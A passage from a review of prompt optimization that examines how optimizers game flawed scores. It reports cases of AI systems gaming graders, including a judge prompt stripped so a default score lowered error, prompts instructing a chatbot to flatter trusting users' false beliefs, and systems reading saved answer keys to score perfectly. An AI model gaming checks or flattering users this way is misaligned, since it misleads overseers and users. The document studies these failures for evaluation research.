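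All 1,629 unreadable responses were exactly 200 tokens long, and they made up 98.4% of the new citation violations. They also account for the rise in length violations with MIPROv2's prompts: the share of unreadable responses rose by 46.3 points and length violations by 46.1, so hardly any answers had actually become too long.

Han and Kim then ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The violation figures are net changes from the seed, in percentage points:

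| HotpotQA | Token limit | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable responses (%) | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| | 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Exact matches (%) | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| Citation violations | 200 | – | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Length violations | 200 | – | +26.6 | +46.1 | +13.6 |
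| | 1,024 | – | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The extra violations disappeared, and MIPROv2 went from the least accurate optimizer to the most accurate. With the higher limit, the model still declined about 88 to 90% of the unanswerable questions under the optimized prompts, compared with 89% under the seed prompt. The score did not reward this behavior. Every tuning question had an answer in its context, so a prompt that never let the model abstain would have lost no points.

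The format instruction fared worse. The model wrote reasoning before the JSON object in 26 to 62% of responses, compared with 2.7% with the seed prompt. Responses to the seed prompt also broke the format rule on 90% of questions, but mostly by putting code markup around the object, which software can easily strip. A strict program rejects responses that begin with reasoning, but a tolerant one can read them if the token limit is high enough.

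Han and Kim did not test how much of the accuracy gain came from the reasoning. Some of the gain probably came from matching the expected wording. The seed scored only 35% on SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is a phrase in the supplied passage, and exact match gives no credit for a correct answer that is worded differently.

### Why both safeguards failed

To succeed, a safeguard had to prevent at least half of the new violations and lower exact match by no more than one point. One of the two safeguards tested checked the best three candidates from each run and rejected any with a net increase in violations. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 candidates because of the cut-off answers, so it returned the seed every time and lost the whole gain in accuracy. The rule was also too strict for small samples. In three runs, even the seed failed by one or two questions when retested. Han and Kim did not repeat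 this check with the higher token limit, under which far fewer candidates might have failed.

The other safeguard applied during the search. Any response that broke a requirement scored zero, and the optimizer received a description of the violation. On HotpotQA, GEPA's share of strictly valid JSON rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, but its exact matches fell by 6 points and TextGrad's fell by 14. MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt in all six of its question-answering runs, for unclear reasons. The seed prompt broke the format rule so often that it scored close to zero under this safeguard, which gave the search a poor starting point.

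These safeguards were deliberately simple. More elaborate methods tune a prompt for several goals at once, but Han and Kim cite *When Gradients Collide* (2026), in which tuning judge prompts for several criteria failed to improve on the initial prompt in 6 of 10 set-ups.

### Scores from a model acting as judge

Many optimizers take their score from another language model, called a judge, because code cannot tell whether, for example, a legal explanation is sound. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures from months of running such optimizers on contracts, compliance policies and code. One judge compared a system's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with set phrases full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%,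 but the system's precision at finding defects did not improve.

The size of that jump is uncertain. Wahi's compliance suites had at most 19 cases each, and no single total of 19 or fewer cases could produce both percentages, so the two rates probably come from different sets of cases.

Another optimizer was revising the prompt for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings. The surrounding software silently filled in a 3 each time. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the optimizer kept the new prompt. A constant 3 can have a lower error than a judge that rates too generously. For example, if people rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5, the judge is off by 1.25 points on average, while a constant 3 is off by 0.5.

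Wahi also reports a judge prompt that overfitted. It matched the reference score exactly on 80% of the 15 code folders used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full suite of 54. If the suite includes those 15, as the description suggests, the prompt matched it on 12 of them and on 16 of the other 39 (41%). Overfitting is the most likely reason for the drop, but the labels also differed. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 folders, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the rest, so the 51.9% does not measure agreement with people.

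Four rounds of rewriting the scoring guide brought no improvement. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi concludes that constraints on the output generally work better than advice, but this was a single run, and the gain was five folders over the previous version and three over the original guide.

One way to look for gaming is to score the optimized prompt with a different judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, did this with questions from Swiss law exams. They started from a hand-written prompt and tuned it with ProTeGi, using either a lenient judge or a strict one. Averaging their results over four answering models gives these gains, in points out of 100:

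| Judge used for tuning | Gain according to the lenient judge | Gain according to the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Strict | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Most of the gain remained when a different judge did the scoring, so the prompts were not merely exploiting one model's habits. Tuning with the lenient judge gave better results even when the strict judge did the scoring. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's criticism led to narrow prohibitions, some about particular articles of law, while the lenient judge's led to general advice on structuring an answer.

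Two judges can still share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found more methodical legal analysis, but every improved answer was also longer. Some of the improvement is probably real, though ten answers picked for their large gains cannot show how much.

### Instructions stricter than the task

Prompts can also game a score that comes from code. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, optimized 148 IFEval requests one at a time, choosing those that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Their method, PrefPO, has a model compare the outputs of two prompts and then revise the prompt whose output lost. They compared it with TextGrad:

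| | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO, told to make minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests passed in all 20 attempts | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| Average length relative to the original | 14.7 times | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Prompts flagged for gaming | 86% | 37% | 31% |

A typical trick was to tighten a limit. When a user asked for at least 50 sentences, TextGrad's prompt specified exactly 65. This raises the pass rate by leaving a margin for miscounting, but it forbids most responses the user would have accepted.

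GPT-4.1 assigned the flags, and no human checked them. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized requests, so the difference between methods is more reliable than the rates. In a separate blind test of prompt quality, staff at the company behind PrefPO preferred PrefPO's prompts to TextGrad's, but their ratings agreed poorly with one another.

TextGrad's prompt for a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, which had to end with a given sentence, grew to 4,002 characters. It banned apostrophes and quotation marks throughout the poem and told the model to check the numerical code of the final character. PrefPO's prompt for the same task had 350 characters, and both prompts passed every attempt. On nine reasoning tasks, TextGrad's prompts averaged 85.0% and sometimes reached about 10,000 characters, while existing prompts with three worked examples averaged 82.9%.

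### Weights, selection and prompts

A flawed score can also cause problems in training that changes a model's weights and in best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares both with prompt optimization. The comparison is theoretical, and its main example of a gamed prompt is the vocabulary case above, so the paper is not independent evidence that the problem is common.

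Best-of-n can only return answers that the model already produces, but more attempts make it more likely that one of them fools the grader. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of producing such an answer, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of including one, and 1,000 attempts have a 99% chance. A prompt that exploits the grader's mistakes applies its shortcut to every later input, although anyone can read the prompt and restore the old version. Training can make a very rare behaviour common, and the changed weights are hard to interpret.

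A method that can make only small changes to a model's behaviour can be more exposed to grader errors than one that can make large changes. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, all worthless, where the grader wrongly gives the second a score of 1. Suppose one method can only change the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and another only to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first change is much larger, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.280 against 0.013, but it lowers the average score from 0.33 to 0.15, so an optimizer would reject it. The second change raises the score to 0.40 by exploiting the error.

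Limiting the change in behaviour still gives some protection. If the grader's errors lie in a range of width M, and d is the divergence from the original answers, then

change in the grader's average error ≤ M × √(d/2)

For the small change above, M is 1, the limit is 0.08, and the actual change is 0.07. Capping the number of edits to a prompt does not guarantee such a limit, because one added line can greatly change the answers.

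Wahi concludes that no method is always safest. In a made-up example with five possible answers, the stand-in for prompt optimization did better than best-of-n when the grader overrated rare answers. But when the grader overrated a common answer, the stand-in raised the score from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

### How much a readable prompt helps a reviewer

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) provides the best evidence that reading the optimized prompt helps. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately exploitable scoring. One task rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users. The optimized prompt contained explicit instructions to confirm the suspicions of users who follow advice without checking it, and to debunk those of users who consult professionals.

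Most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it in plain English. Such descriptions appeared less consistently in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the same flaws. Deleting the lines that described the exploitation reduced it and generally kept the legitimate gains, but in a few cases the remaining wording seemed harmless and still caused some exploitation. A prompt may also not mention a trick that the model already used before optimization.

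A reader who knows the subject can also notice when a prompt has lost a requirement. In one of Wahi's cases, a data error had labeled an agreement compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The optimizer then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt, which improved the score. A lawyer comparing the two versions would probably have objected to the deletion.

Other failures are hard to see by reading the prompt. In Han and Kim's question-answering runs, the key phrase of a requirement was still in the optimized prompt in 61 of 63 cases, but violations had risen in 27 of those. Checking only that the rules were still there would have missed this. The increase came mostly from a token limit set outside the prompt, so Han and Kim recommend reporting the share of unreadable and cut-off responses next to the score.

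Wahi had a language model review every proposed edit before testing it. Over about fifty rounds, six approved edits lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A human reviewer might have done better, but would also have had to predict the model's behaviour from the wording.

The most extreme gaming Wahi described involved file access rather than the prompt. Systems that could read files found saved answer keys and scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test, compared with 68.1% without that access. One test case exposed them because it mistakenly required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, an answer only a system that had seen the key would give. Wahi now plants such impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate.

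## Reports from applied work

Most of the trials so far used public benchmarks and prompts that researchers wrote for the experiment. Reports from applied work each describe one team working on a particular task. They include details that benchmark scores leave out, such as how many hours a prompt took to develop or which requests a provider's filter blocked. They aren't enough to rank the methods, because a typical report covers one engineer or one optimizer run and a small test set.

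### Twenty hours on one prompt

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) describes how its lead author, an experienced prompt engineer, tried to detect signs of suicidal crisis in posts from an online support forum. The sign he looked for was "entrapment", a desire to escape an unbearable situation combined with a belief that there is no way out. Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts. He developed his prompts on 121 and kept the other 100 for testing. The work took about 20 hours and 47 recorded steps.

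At first, GPT-4 Turbo kept giving mental health advice instead of classifying the post, so the engineer switched to another version of GPT-4. He then measured each prompt by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that show entrapment) and recall (the share of entrapment posts that the model flags).

The early prompts flagged far too many posts. To reduce the false alarms, the prompt writer told the model to flag only people who explicitly say that they feel trapped. He also pasted in an email about the project's aims, accidentally including it twice. To build the best prompt, he had the model label ten posts and explain each label. When a label was wrong, he supplied the right one and asked the model to explain that instead. He then put the posts, explanations and labels in the prompt.

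| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Description and ten labelled posts | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Description, doubled email and rule about explicit statements | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| The same with ten labelled posts and explanations (best prompt) | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Best prompt with the email only once | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
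| Best prompt with the names in the email changed | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Best prompt without the email | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

(One passage in the paper swaps the best prompt's precision and recall.)

The evidence that the doubled email had an effect is weak, though Schulhoff and colleagues treat it as a sign of how unpredictable prompting is. If about a fifth of the development posts showed entrapment, as in the test set, the fall in recall from 0.86 to 0.74 amounts to about three posts. Rerunning the same prompt could also change its F1 by up to 0.04, even at settings meant to remove randomness. The engineer picked the best of dozens of prompts using these same posts, so the chosen prompt's score is probably too high.

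The rule about explicit statements was a more serious mistake. Clinical experts who read the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although missing someone at risk may be worse than raising a false alarm. The rule nevertheless stayed in the best prompt. A person tuning a prompt by hand can drift away from the purpose of a task, much as an optimizer can. Schulhoff and colleagues conclude that prompt engineers need regular contact with experts in the subject.

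Finally, they ran a DSPy optimizer for 16 rounds on the same development posts. Its best prompt contained 15 labelled posts and one example with reasoning, but left out the email and the mistaken rule. On the test posts, the prompt had a precision of 0.385, a recall of 0.952 and an F1 of 0.548. These figures imply that it flagged 52 of the 100 posts and found 20 of the 21 that showed entrapment. Flagging every post would have given an F1 of 0.35.

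According to Schulhoff and colleagues, the engineer's own prompts did much worse than the optimizer's on the test posts. Some of the difference may come from the model, because the optimizer used a different version of GPT-4 from the one the engineer had chosen. Schulhoff and colleagues also tested a DSPy prompt with slight manual changes, and conclude that automation combined with human revision worked best. They may well be right, but with 21 positive posts, a few answers could decide which of two DSPy prompts scores higher.

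### Evaluators for a bank's customer support

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots at the bank Nubank. People wrote and revised the chatbots' instructions. An optimizer, GEPA, revised the prompts of evaluators, which are language models that check the chatbots' conversations for particular faults. One evaluator checks whether the chatbot collected a complete delivery address before sending a replacement card.

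Three analysts judged each conversation and wrote down their reasons, and the majority verdict counted as correct. GEPA then tuned a short starter prompt for each evaluator, with GPT-4.1 mini as the evaluating model. The last three columns give the percentage of correct verdicts on test conversations:

| What the evaluator checks | Labelled conversations | Always the most common verdict | Starter prompt | GEPA's prompt |
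|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to reissue a card | 888 | 51.11 | 77.78 | 82.00 |
| Collection of the address | 90 | 77.78 | 68.88 | 88.89 |
| Checking of delivery data | 816 | 56.62 | 58.07 | 73.01 |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.11 | 74.00 | 76.89 |

Only 30% of each set was used for testing. The delivery test set had about 245 conversations, and GEPA's prompt got about 37 more right than the starter prompt, far more than luck would explain. The address test set had 27 conversations. GEPA's prompt got 24 right and the starter prompt averaged between 18 and 19, while always giving the most common verdict would get 21 right.

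The published confidence interval for the 88.89% accuracy has zero width because it measures only the variation between five repeated runs, which evidently all gave the same score. Given the small number of conversations, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 96%.

Gupta and colleagues take the starter prompt's 68.88% as a warning about manual prompt engineering. But this prompt was deliberately brief, at about 12 lines, and left out rules that the analysts applied. With it, the evaluator penalized chatbots for not collecting an address even when nobody needed a new card or the customer had confirmed the address on file. GEPA used the analysts' written reasons to write a prompt of about 80 lines with a four-step decision procedure. As in GEPA's original trials, nobody tested a prompt that a person had written from the same material. The 77.78% from always giving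 the same verdict is also a misleading target, since such an evaluator is useless for finding faults.

Another result suggests that GEPA's prompts made different models agree more often. Gupta and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of conversations on which two models give the same verdict, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two models agree on 90% of conversations and chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.8. For failures to reissue a card, κ between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini rose from 0 to 0.745. Gupta and colleagues attribute the 0 to GPT-4.1 mini giving every conversation the same verdict with the starter prompt. Because the conversations are evenly divided, a model that did this would be right about half the time, not the reported 77.78%, so the two results can't both describe the same set-up.

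The card-delivery chatbot's net promoter score, a measure of customer satisfaction, rose 37 points from that of its first version. By then the team had also given the chatbot new tools, step-by-step procedures and the ability to reissue cards, so the rise does not measure how much optimizing the evaluators' prompts helped.

### Small tests and practical obstacles

Lemos and colleagues tried DSPy on five tasks from a company's workflow, and two of their test sets were even smaller. One had 21 conversations and tested an agent that decides which of several AI agents should speak next, so the gain of about 5 points mentioned earlier is a difference of one conversation. The other had 13 examples and tested a detector of contradictions in prompts, which gained 17.8 points.

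Some of the larger gain came from changes made by hand. Lemos and colleagues started with a long hand-written prompt that scored 46.2%. They replaced it with a shorter instruction that named three types of contradiction, which scored 53.8%, and the optimizer raised this to 64.0%. Accuracy reached 76.9% after they gave a modified optimizer hand-written constraints, such as a rule that any inconsistency must score zero. The four prompts got 6, 7, about 8 and 10 examples right.

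Their account of what went wrong is more informative than these scores. When they tried to tune a detector of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), the provider's content filter blocked most of the requests, so they had to abandon optimizing the instruction and searched only over worked examples. For a coding task, they used a language model as the judge and showed it a reference answer. The judge gave zero to correct code that differed from the reference, so they removed the reference answers.

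Moving a finished prompt into the company's own software also caused problems. On the coding task, the original prompt scored 87.5%, while the optimized instruction scored 90% in a simple format and 83% in a copy of DSPy's format. DSPy's developers said that prompts can lose quality outside the framework because they depend on how it calls the model. A team that plans to use an optimized prompt in other software should therefore test it there.

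### How prompt choices can change a study's conclusion

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts and then run statistical tests on the labels. A researcher might have a model mark each sentence in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. A badly chosen prompt can lead such a study to a false conclusion.

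Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested whether labels from language models lead to the same statistical conclusions as human labels. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. For each of 2,361 hypotheses about a difference between two groups of texts, they ran the test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted an error when only one of the two sets of labels produced a significant difference, or when both did but in opposite directions.

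Their overall risk is

½ × (false-positive rate + missed-effect rate + reversed-effect rate)

The false-positive rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates cover the rest. For GPT-4o, the three rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, which gives a risk of about 31%. Models with around 70 billion parameters had similar risks, and those with about 1 billion had a risk of 50%, close to the 53% that random labels would give.

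High accuracy does not rule out such errors. Suppose Labour and the Conservatives each have 1,000 sentences, of which 20% are really right-wing. If a model labels every sentence correctly except for 50 Conservative ones that it wrongly marks as right-wing, it is 97.5% accurate overall. But its labels put the right-wing share at 25% for the Conservatives and 20% for Labour, a difference that a standard test would call significant (p ≈ 0.007). The comparison depends on whether the mistakes fall evenly on both parties, which an accuracy score does not measure.

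#### The resemblance to p-hacking

A researcher who labels the same texts with several reasonable prompts and keeps the labels that make the result significant is doing much the same thing as p-hacking, which means running many tests and reporting only a significant one. At the usual 5% threshold, a test gives a significant result one time in 20 when there is no real effect, so 20 independent tests have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of producing at least one. The difference is that the researcher varies the data instead of the analysis, and a reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell. Selecting a prompt this way distorts the study's finding, whereas selecting the one with the best validation score inflates that score.

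Baumann and colleagues found that for 94.4% of hypotheses without a significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. When they allowed only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. In 68.3% of cases with a real difference, some combination reversed it. They write that a handful of paraphrases is enough to make almost anything significant, but the 94.4% comes from 90 or more combinations per task, so it does not show how often rewording alone would produce a significant difference with a single model.

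In a separate analysis, the type of prompt seemed to matter little. Whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was together accounted for about 0.1% of the variation that a statistical model could explain. This does not contradict the results above, because the analysis covered only those two features and controlled for label accuracy, which hides any benefit of a prompt that improves accuracy. The model also explained only 15% of the variation in errors. In addition, a change of wording can reverse individual conclusions without changing the average error rate.

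#### Corrections with human labels

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false-positive rate at 30 to 38%. Discarding the model's labels and analysing 100 human-labelled texts reduced it to about 10%.

Two statistical corrections keep the model's labels but use the human ones to estimate their errors. In design-based supervised learning, people label a random sample in which every text has a known chance π of being included. In simplified form, each sampled text then gets the value

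model's label + (human label − model's label) / π

and every other text keeps the model's label. Suppose π is 0.1 and the model has wrongly labelled ten texts 1 instead of 0. On average, people check one of them. It gets the value 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9, which cancels the nine errors that nobody checked. If people happen to check two of the ten, however, the total is 8 − 18 = −10. The correction is right on average but adds noise, and noise makes real differences harder to detect.

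The other correction, confidence-driven inference, asks the model how confident it is in each label and sends more of the likely errors to people. It reduced the false-positive rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives considerably. However, the corrections missed more real effects than simply mixing human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points.

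With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. This comparison favours human labels somewhat, because the reference results also came from human labels of the same texts. In a dataset of 2,000 texts, 1,000 labels are half of the reference data.

The study tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the error rates may be lower today. To guard against deliberate selection, Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report the results of every combination they try. This remedy does not depend on which models they use.

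### Developers' advice on emphatic wording

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude models, advises against forceful instructions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Earlier models sometimes failed to use a tool when they should have, and users often compensated by writing in capitals or adding words like "critical". The two newer models respond more strongly to such prompts and may use tools too often. The guide recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". It also recommends giving a reason for a rule. For example, instead of just writing "NEVER use ellipses", one can explain that a speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them.

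Other models may need more direction. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that later model tends to reason instead of calling tools, and users who want more tool use should explain when and how to use the tools. Nubank's team had a similar experience with GPT-5, which needed an explicit instruction to look up the customer data that its answers often depended on. GPT-4.1 had inferred this need from context. An instruction can be explicit without being emphatic, so these observations are compatible with the advice to soften commands. Anthropic still uses capitals in at least one example, a sample design prompt for Opus 4.8 that begins with "NEVER".

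Models that follow instructions more strictly can also make an old prompt look worse. Anthropic gives the example of a code review prompt with an instruction to report only serious problems. Opus 4.8 may find more bugs than earlier models but follow this instruction more strictly, and so report fewer. A team that counts reported bugs could mistake this for a loss of ability.

Anthropic also found that it had given its coding agent, Claude Code, too many rules. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of the agent's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told the agent to write no code comments by default, even though other instructions in the same request might ask for documentation. The new prompt tells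 it to match the style of the surrounding code.

This is a developer's observation, not a controlled experiment. Anthropic published no scores or number of test tasks, so outsiders can't tell how large a drop in performance the evaluations could have missed. The company also moved some instructions into separate files that the agent loads when needed, so it could still use some of what was removed from the main prompt. Because so much changed at once, the result does not isolate the effect of emphatic wording.

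Gong and Wen linked a milder form of emphasis, reminders such as "make sure to", with smaller accuracy gains, mostly on one arithmetic dataset. A direct test of Anthropic's advice would give a model the same tasks with a plain and an emphatic version of one instruction, and count both unnecessary and missed tool calls. Counting only the unnecessary calls would favour the plain version even if it made the model skip calls it should have made.
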